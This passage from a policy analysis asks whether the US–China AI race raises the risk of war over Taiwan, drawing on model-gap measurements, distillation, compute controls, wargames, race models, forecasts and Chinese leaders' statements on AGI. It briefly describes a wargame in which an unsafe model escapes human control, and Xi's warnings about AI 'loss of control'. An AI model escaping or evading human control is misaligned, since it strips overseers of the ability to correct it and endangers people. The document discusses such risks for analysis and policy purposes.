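Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance to Washington more than to Beijing, which would want the island even without its chip plants. American AI companies have become more dependent on Taiwan. AMD's Helios system, which competes with Nvidia's, relies on several Taiwanese suppliers, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (May 2026) likewise argues that a country trying to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the industry behind AI.

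This is a good objection to the idea that AI has made China want Taiwan more, but it doesn't refute the second version, in which China attacks because the island matters to the United States. The more American AI depends on Taiwan, the more damage an attack would do. Hsiao's doubts about Arizona support this version, since they imply that the United States will still be vulnerable when the AI race is decided.

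American dependence on Taiwan's chips also gives Washington a stronger reason to fight. Bloomberg Economics expects that China could probably overwhelm Taiwan if Taiwan fought alone, but that American intervention could deny China victory. If AI makes intervention more likely, it lowers China's chance of taking the island just when losing the chips would hurt the United States most. A missile strike on the plants might still cut off the chips, but it would not give Beijing control of Taiwan and would give the United States an immediate cause for war.

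The expansion of the Arizona plants would then give Beijing reasons both to attack early and to wait. The later it attacked, the less it would slow American AI, which is why Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see a closing window. But Washington would also have less to lose if Taiwan fell, and might be less willing to defend it. A Chinese government that cared mainly about unification, as Hsiao, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick all believe it does, could reasonably prefer to wait for that willingness to weaken.

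## The argument that China would do better to wait

In spring 2025 Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel at CNAS why the American lead in AI had not already done more to destabilize relations with China. He said that in Xi's place he would find the lead "nearly intolerable". According to Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), the panel largely left the question unanswered.

One possible answer is that Chinese leaders expect to do better by waiting. They could have three reasons, which depend on different beliefs:

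- **Following.** China could copy American AI soon after it appears and use it at least as well. Beijing would have to believe that copying will remain possible, and that China could live through a short American monopoly.
- **Catching up.** Chinese developers could draw level, so that no American monopoly would last. Beijing would have to believe that the gap is closing and that a shortage of chips won't reopen it.
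- **Better military odds.** The PLA could have a better chance of taking Taiwan in the 2030s. Beijing would have to believe that AI and industrial growth will help an invader more than the defenders. This reason would apply even if AGI never arrived.

### Letting the United States go first

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to see the Americans reach AGI first if they expected China to be better at using it. Attacking American projects could then be counterproductive, because it would destroy work China hoped to copy. Espionage would become a priority. Mueller offers this only as a possibility and gives no evidence that Beijing has chosen this approach.

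A follower can learn from published research, from people who change employers, and from spies. It can also download open models, which anyone can run and modify. Open models currently offer China little that it doesn't already have, because the best ones are Chinese. In November 2026, the three highest-scoring open models in rankings by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, came from the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI.

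Chinese developers have learned more from closed American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then used 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Distillation appeals to developers because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

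A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, China's position in AI depends on access to American models that American companies can take away.

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because of such safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). In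 October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely. A longer lag would hurt, but at nine months China would still be a close follower.

Secrecy would do more damage. DeepSeek's estimate concerns models that American companies sell to the public. If a company kept its strongest model for its own research, Chinese developers could not distill it and might not know how far behind they were. They would then depend on espionage, which Lifland and colleagues expect would probably work. But Beijing could not be sure of that, and it would still need the chips to use what it stole.

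### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap by taking a Chinese model, finding the American model that performed about equally well, and counting the months between their release dates. Epoch AI, a research organization, does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

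p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made a similar comparison for cyber tasks alone, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*.

| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
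| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, quoted by Clark | First half of 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, in The News International | October 2026 | Their own models and the best American ones | 3 to 6 months |

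The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from UK AISI, which had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The other estimates use different tests and models, so the differences between them don't show a trend.

Developers' own results tend to make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

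A small average percentage gap can also mislead, because it can come from tests that are too easy to separate the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives Stanford's figure for March as 2.7%, and an October estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence of about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% against 78% when the task was to rewrite software in a different programming language. CAISI's overall ability scores imply that GPT-5.5 had about twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

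Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, convinced some Americans that the United States had lost its AI lead. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of useful tasks, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It also became the first Chinese model to lead a ranking based on people's judgments of models' web design code. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with the estimates of a six- to twelve-month US lead that had reassured US policymakers. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up.

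Kimi K3 did much worse on harder problems. It solved about 39% of the most difficult tasks in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, where some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The clearest shortfall was in hacking, which the British and American governments' institutes tested in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In tests on 41 software vulnerabilities, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

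Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, notes in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put Kimi K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. China therefore still looks more like a fast follower than a country that has suddenly reached the frontier. That is enough to support the argument about following, which holds even if China lags, but the argument about catching up holds only if the gap also closes on hard tasks.

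Chinese leaders may be hearing a more optimistic account. In China Daily, a state newspaper, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. The same article quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, on China's weaknesses in difficult reasoning and original innovation. A leader who believed Zhang's figure would see little reason to fight over an American lead, even if CAISI's figure was more accurate.

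### The gap in compute

China is much further behind in compute than in models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released three months later. It estimates that xAI used about 33 times as much to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Most of these figures are rough because the companies don't publish them.

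Chinese models have stayed close to American ones because their developers get more out of each chip. But Moonshot needed size as well as efficiency for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), up from 1 trillion in its predecessors. Artificial Analysis found in July that K3 cost $0.94 per task to run, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and about three times as much as Z.AI's GLM-5.2. If further progress requires even larger models, a shortage of chips will matter more.

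American policy is now making that shortage worse. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, which let them avoid the ban on importing the chips. Since November 19, 2026, they have needed an American license to use clusters abroad equal to roughly 750 or more Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot canceled a $150 million deal for computing in Indonesia, according to The News International. The company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times.

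Compute would also limit what China could do with a model as good as the best American one. Running a model takes chips, so a country with a tenth of the chips could run far fewer copies. For an army or an economy, the number of copies could matter more than a few months' difference in quality.

Beijing has some reason to expect this to change, because computing depends on electricity as well as chips. Electricity is the biggest bottleneck for new data centers in the United States, and China is expected to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, according to VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*. If Chinese factories learned to make competitive chips, China could power them more easily. But a Chinese leader would be counting on a breakthrough in chipmaking that Huawei hasn't yet achieved despite heavy state support. Until then,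 the gap in models could continue to narrow while the gap in compute widened.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The history of earlier technologies suggests that using AGI widely may matter more than inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how industrial revolutions changed which countries led the world economy. He thinks that applying a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, widely across a country's industries matters more than dominating the newest industries, which is a common explanation for economic leadership. The theory implies that China could let the United States invent AGI and still come out ahead by applying it more widely, though Ding does not draw that conclusion.

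In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States rose further by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through much of its manufacturing. It had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could do that work. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, but American businesses adopted computers more widely, and Japan did not overtake the United States. In each case the benefits took decades to arrive, so a lead of a few months would have made little difference.

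The same reasoning applies to weapons. Suppose the United States obtained a useful AI capability eight months before China, and American forces took four years from that point to put it into service. If Chinese forces took only three years after China obtained it, they would have it in service four months before the Americans.

China has advantages in putting AI to use. Beijing aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. According to VandeHei, more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. Chinese models are also popular abroad because they are cheap. In the 30 days to early October 2026, developers used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash more than any other model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

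Ding doubts that China will win this contest. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he argued that observers overrate China's technological strength because they focus on what it invents, when it has been much worse at spreading new technology through its economy. His theory therefore supports only part of the fast-follower argument. It implies that China would have less to fear from a short American lead, but not that China could count on making better use of AGI. Some evidence since 2023 favors China, such as its cheap models and many robots, but these don't prove that ordinary Chinese firms are using AI well.

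AGI might also spread faster than earlier technologies. Electricity spread slowly partly because factories had to be redesigned and too few people knew how to do it. An AI that could do the engineering itself might remove some of that delay. The country with more compute, for now the United States, could then adopt AGI faster.

### Would the PLA's odds improve?

The military argument for waiting starts from China's industrial strength. The Chinese company DJI has more than 70% of the world drone market, and China dominates refining for 19 of the 20 minerals that the International Energy Agency tracks as essential to AI and related technologies. If wars come to depend on huge numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, China is better placed than the United States to build them.

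AI could also help the PLA find targets. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and better AI could locate more of them faster. Fearon thinks dispersed and mobile forces could counter much of this, provided the defenders had time to adapt.

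Taiwan has been slow to adopt military AI. Chao and Bresnick (2026), in *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, found that its armed forces were only beginning to do so. They reviewed everything Taiwan's military journals and its defense ministry's think tank had published on AI in Mandarin since 2023, nearly 50 articles in all. About a third of these discussed Taiwan's own problems. The same publications had carried nearly 90 articles on unmanned systems.

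Taiwanese defense experts identified barriers to military AI in six areas: governance, digital infrastructure, data, cybersecurity, cooperation with civilian companies, and skilled staff. The defense ministry had no common framework or technical standards for military AI, so each service might build its own system. That could waste money and make it harder for Taiwanese forces to share data with each other or with the Americans. Taiwan has set up a defense innovation office and an AI office since 2024, but the ministry has often failed to carry out reforms, and the two main parties disagree about defense spending.

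These problems would probably take years to fix, which weakens the case for attacking soon. If Taiwan's defenses are improving slowly, Beijing loses little by waiting and can watch for faster improvement. However, public articles don't fully show what an army is doing, and Taiwan's own forces are only part of the defense. The United States could bring in AI-enabled weapons much faster than Taiwan could develop them.

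The larger doubt is whether AI will help an invader at all. Fearon guesses that it will favor defenders, and he mentions mines that a defender could control much more precisely, which would be useful on the approaches to Taiwan's beaches. If AI does favor defenders, China's lead in drones might matter less, because Taiwan would need far fewer drones to sink an invasion fleet than China would need to protect it.

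Fearon expects AGI to make it easier to hack into military systems, and thinks this would leave both sides less confident that any complex operation would work. An amphibious invasion is among the most complex military operations. A Chinese commander who couldn't tell whether the enemy had compromised his systems would have a reason to wait, but he might have the same doubt ten years later.

Waiting could be worthwhile even if China's chance of success improved slowly. In the earlier example, attacking immediately was worth 2 to China. If its chance of success rose from 50% to 80% only after ten years, waiting until then would be worth about 3.7, as long as the status quo kept its value in the meantime.

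### What delay could cost Beijing

The most serious objection to waiting is that a lead of months might be enough if AI progress became very fast. China could then face a far more capable rival even if it were no more months behind than it is today. A country six months behind is missing half a year's progress at the historical rate, and a full year's worth at double that rate, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic. At ten times the historical rate, it would be missing five years' worth, about the difference between the models of late 2021, before ChatGPT, and those of late 2026.

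An American AI lead would threaten China's position on Taiwan only if the United States could use it before China caught up. Building new ships and missiles would take too long, but using AI to improve cyberattacks and planning might not. A lead that came this quickly, though, would leave Beijing little time to attack. An invasion would take months to prepare, and cutting off chips from Taiwan would take even longer to slow American AI. Very fast progress could therefore make waiting dangerous for China without making an early attack any more likely to work.

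Xi's age is a more personal reason not to wait. He was born in June 1953 and would be 82 by the middle of 2035. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, he has tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist Party rule during his lifetime. If he waited for the PLA to become much stronger in the 2030s, a successor might win the victory he wanted for himself. But a failed invasion would ruin his legacy more surely than leaving the island to someone else, so his age gives him a reason to hurry only if he thinks he would win.

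China's population will also continue to age. It has fallen for four years in a row, and the number of people over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population. Over several decades this could weaken the economy that pays for the PLA, but it is a poor reason to attack in the next few years. Youth unemployment is 19%, so China doesn't yet lack young people for its factories or its army, and robots could replace some of the workers it loses later.

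Public opinion in Taiwan may be the hardest problem for Beijing to wait out. So few Taiwanese consider themselves exclusively Chinese that voluntary unification is hard to imagine, and waiting may not make it more likely. If Chinese leaders decided that it had become impossible, they would lose one of their reasons for tolerating the status quo. But Taiwan's voters can dislike unification and still avoid declaring independence, and a stronger PLA would give them more reason to be careful.

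## What simulations, game models and forecasts show

No government has yet had to decide whether to start a war because a rival was about to build AGI. Researchers have instead had people act out the decision, modeled it as a mathematical game, or asked forecasters how likely a war is.

### Acting out the crisis

In at least one simulation, competition over AI made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. In September 2025, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams race to build AGI. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. In the game's 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion. Before any invasion took place, one team released a model in the game's 2027 without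 being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

The link between chips and invasion came from the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, not from a player weighing the choice on Beijing's behalf. The rules also assume that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. The game's creators admit that it is a flawed tool for prediction, and Gruetzemacher wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how fast things could go wrong. The session therefore shows that informed people find this route to war plausible, but it provides very little evidence of how likely the route is.

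In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the US president's top national security officials and recommend a response to a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". He counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, which implies about 13 players a session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. US intelligence agencies tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

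The players faced the same crisis but gave very different advice depending on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected a big advantage for whoever reached it first wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to skip its normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI but might destabilize the military relationship with China. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity would have given up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

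The exercise is reasonable evidence about how Washington might behave if it feared a Chinese AGI. It also fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the United States could be the more dangerous party in an AGI race. But nobody in the exercise played a Chinese leader, and the early-action argument is about Chinese leaders who fear an American AGI. Those leaders might reason the same way about first-mover advantages, or they might not believe such advantages exist.

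RAND's Breakwater simulation, from April 2026, addresses the question more directly. It varies beliefs about AGI timelines and is designed to identify triggers of preventive attack. If players attacked when they expected AGI soon and waited when they expected it late, that would be good evidence that a timeline can change the decision, but not evidence of which timeline Xi believes.

An American playing Xi in a simulation may misjudge how Beijing would react. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door simulation from the 2010s that had real Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The Chinese participants were alarmed because they thought the carrier was now perfectly placed to begin combat operations, and harder to hit. An American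 playing Beijing could easily have found the move reassuring, and the organizers would have wrongly concluded that Beijing would too. In a simulation about AGI, an American playing Xi might wrongly assume that Beijing would see a new AI model as decisive.

The small number of games is another weakness. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks reviewed wargames that described themselves as analytic and found that most had not adequately quantified statistical significance, accounted for bias or run enough control games. Six runs of Two Moonshots are enough to show that beliefs about first-mover advantage can change people's advice, but far too few to estimate how often a crisis would end in war.

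A Taiwan wargame can also include AI without making it a cause of the war. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise that CSIS, a Washington think tank, held in July 2026 for members of Congress, who had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Such an exercise can test whether the United States is ready for such a war, but not whether AI would cause one.

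### Two models of the race

In a formal model, the players' choices follow entirely from the payoffs the modeler assigns. The results therefore don't depend on which people take part, and it is easier to see which assumption leads to a bad outcome.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose either to develop AGI at a normal pace or to race by putting less effort into reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either races, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and instability between great powers. The countries are equally likely to be first if they move at the same pace, but one that keeps to the normal pace while its rival races has a smaller chance, x.

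If the rival is holding back, racing pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by improving its chance of being first, and the right side is the danger it creates. As an invented example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%. The left side is then 2, and the payoffs depend on the danger as follows:

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
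|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 3 each |

If c is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 5, although they would have got 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if it expects the rival to race, it will also race, because it faces the danger either way. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

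The race depends on the assumption that coming first is worth much more than coming second. If the loser could copy AGI quickly, so that B was 8 instead of 2, the left side would fall to 0.5, and both countries could hold back even if c were only 1. This is a simple version of the fast-follower argument. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second-mover advantage, in which following is worth more than leading, would change the game, but they don't model it.

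They do model the timing of AGI. In another version of the game, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each earns C if both hold back, and a country that races alone earns F. If each country has to pick one pace and keep to it, holding back is stable when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With the original numbers and c at 1, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back has to earn about 0.11 more per round than racing for restraint to hold. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. A nearer AGI therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, as long as holding back earns more than racing in the meantime. For real AI companies, racing may earn more even before AGI arrives, because they tend to make money by releasing better models sooner. In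 that case, restraint fails in this example no matter how near AGI is.

However, conflict in this model means only a faster and riskier race. Neither country has the option to attack or a desire to take Taiwan. The model is useful here because it isolates the belief that the follower will end up far worse off than the leader, which the early-action argument also depends on.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry closer to war, in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, another prisoner's dilemma, their economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each addition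 makes the rivalry less stable.

Surprisingly, repetition makes things worse in Root's model. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, repeated rounds can help, because a country that breaks an understanding can expect its rival to race from then on. The two models agree more about what would make cooperation possible. In Root's model, it becomes possible once AI brings growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. These risks play much the same part as c.

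Root's model produces conflict because it assumes that a country gains more by damaging its rival than by growing alongside it. The closest match in Taiwan's case is a Chinese attack on the chip plants to slow American AI. But the model includes only two countries, so it can't represent Taiwan as an island that China wants for its own sake and might fail to capture.

### Forecasts of an attack

Forecasters have estimated the probability of a war over Taiwan, mostly without asking why it would start. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the user casens (2022) asked, "Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?" The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* covers a wider range of attacks over a much shorter period.

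| Question | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: "Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?" (886 forecasters) | November 2025 | 0.4% by 2026, 10% by 2028 |
| Metaculus: "Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?" (90 forecasters) | November 2025 | 40% before 2030, 70% before 2035 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: will the PLA "invade, blockade, or attack the main island of Taiwan" in "the next six months"? | December 1, 2025 | 1% |

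The invasion question had already resolved "No" for 2025 by that November, so "by 2028" evidently means before January 1, 2028. The 10% therefore covers all of 2027, the year of the PLA's readiness target.

These numbers are rough. Around the start of 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at about 22%, more than double the Metaculus figure. The RAND and Metaculus forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If the chance of any attack was 1% in the six months to June 2026, the chance of a blockade would have to average about 7% in every six months after that to reach 40% before 2030. The risk could rise that quickly, but it is at least as likely that the two groups of forecasters disagree.

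None of these platforms appears to have published an invasion forecast conditional on whether or when AGI arrives. Metaculus does have a forecast with a different condition, *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*. As of June 2026, 19 people had put the chance of an invasion at 10% if China renounced force and 41% if it didn't. A platform could ask the same about AGI: how likely an invasion before 2030 would be if AGI arrived by 2028, and how likely if it didn't.

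Even a clear difference between those two answers would be hard to interpret, because a China that renounced force would differ from today's China in many other ways, and so would a world in which AGI arrived by 2028. The early-action argument also depends on what Beijing expects before AGI arrives. Chinese leaders could attack because they expected a breakthrough that never came, or ignore a real one. A more useful forecast would be conditional on some public sign that Chinese leaders expected the United States to reach AGI soon.

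### A war that comes first

US officials thought China was unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), published on October 1. They cited anti-corruption campaigns, which had set back the PLA's readiness, and Beijing's hope that Taiwan's 2028 election would go its way. AI was not among their main reasons. China might consider force after the election if the Democratic Progressive Party, which leans toward independence, won again, especially if voters reelected President Lai Ching-te.

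If these officials are right about what matters to Beijing, a war could easily come before AGI and for unrelated reasons. How likely that is depends on how soon AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so by its estimate a war in the early 2030s would very probably come first. The case for war coming first also looked strong around the start of 2026, when some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s. It looks weaker under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, in which AI could surpass top experts at nearly everything before Beijing had seen how Taiwan's next president would govern.

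The chance of a war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AGI also matters for AGI forecasts. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts at the start of 2026 didn't mention a conflict over Taiwan, although a war could cut off most of the supply of advanced AI chips. A 10% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 would make little difference to a forecast of AGI in 2027. The risk of war would matter much more to a forecast for the 2030s, because there would be more years in which a war could start and more time for a chip shortage to slow AI down.

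## What Chinese leaders and party documents say about AGI

The argument that China would attack sooner depends on what its leaders expect from AI, and their public statements are the most direct evidence of those expectations. In these statements, they discuss AI at length but say very little about AGI.

Some of these statements and documents carry much more weight than others. The most authoritative are Xi's speeches and the official summaries of meetings of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the party. State Council plans tell ministries and local governments what to work on. Party newspapers and journals explain official policy but also publish essays by scholars and company founders whose views the leadership may not share.

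### A term with two meanings

China's top leaders first used the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*, in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo stressed developing it and building an "innovation ecosystem" around it, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. But *tōngyòng* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase might refer to AI as capable as a person, or just to software, such as a chatbot, that can do many kinds of task.

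A couple of months later the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, explained the term. In early 2025 ChinaTalk published a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic about whether China was racing to AGI. The sceptic cites the *People's Daily* article as evidence that the Politburo used the term in its modest sense, because the article contrasts general AI with AI built for a single task and describes general AI as at an early stage.

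The longer passage that Chan (2026) quotes in *Does China care about AGI?* fits that reading less well. The quoted article equates general AI with "strong AI", which can generalize as people do and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. That is close to what Americans usually mean by AGI. The article is therefore decent evidence that officials thought AGI was a long way off, but it does little to show that they meant something less advanced by the term.

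Officials and businesses also use the term loosely. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. China's industry ministry made AGI a focus of one funding round, along with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described would build data centers with 1,024 AI processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of around 100,000. But the same Chinese phrase can also mean human-level AI, and only the context shows which meaning a speaker intends. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, used it in 2025 for a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, and said AI would go on to surpass people.

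### From the study session to the Five-Year Plan

On April 25, 2025, Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018. The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), doesn't mention AGI. According to the summary, Xi called AI a strategic technology that was leading a new scientific and industrial revolution, and he warned of "unprecedented" risks. He wanted China to be "strongly oriented toward applications", to "face disparities head-on", and to master advanced chips and basic software.

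In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, specialists drew very different conclusions from the summary. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that it left out large language models as well as AGI. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older-generation computer vision researcher. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that Beijing thought it could win the competition by adopting AI widely, without reaching AGI first.

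Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He also thought they increasingly sensed that the United States meant to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use it. The early-action argument requires almost exactly this fear. But the summary supports Triolo only indirectly, by calling for self-reliance in chips, and American export controls would explain that call even if nobody present had thought about AGI.

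During a visit to Shanghai the same month, Xi said that AI was on the verge of explosive growth, according to Geopolitechs's (2025) summary of a July speech in which Premier Li Qiang recalled the remark. Xi might have meant a sudden jump in what machines can do, but he could just as easily have meant a boom in the AI industry.

In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" plan, which has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The plan predicts a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" (quoted in Johnson (2025), *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). Its ambitions are enormous, but they concern using AI in science, industry, consumption and government. Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the plan.

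The term returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. One passage encourages researchers to explore paths toward *tōngyòng* AI. Triolo translates the phrase as artificial general intelligence, and the writer Johanna Costigan as "general-purpose AI".

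Triolo is probably right about what the phrase means. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the plan lists general-purpose large models separately, so the phrase should refer to something beyond them. Costigan is more convincing about the timing. She reads "pathways" as a sign that the goal will take years, and notes that the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, left AGI out. If the leadership had expected AGI in 2027, it would probably have assigned ministries work on it in 2026.

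### Loss of control and an "intelligence explosion"

Xi's warnings about AI became more specific in 2026. At a Politburo study session in January, he raised the danger of losing control of new technologies, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. On July 17, he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and spoke of "loss of control" (*shīkòng*) over AI. Arcesati describes this as his first known use of the phrase for AI alone.

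Xi's speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) offered a rare extended look at his views on AI, because outsiders know his most detailed earlier remarks, made at study sessions, only from summaries. He asked how people should get along with thinking machines. In a passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also urged governments not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, according to Beijing Review's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

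Arcesati thinks Xi may not have meant AI systems pursuing goals of their own. An essay published the day before the speech in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, used a broader idea of human control that included protecting people's own judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group connects the new emphasis on safety to China's progress. When Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced AI as distant. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Beijing also has an interest in looking responsible to foreign governments.

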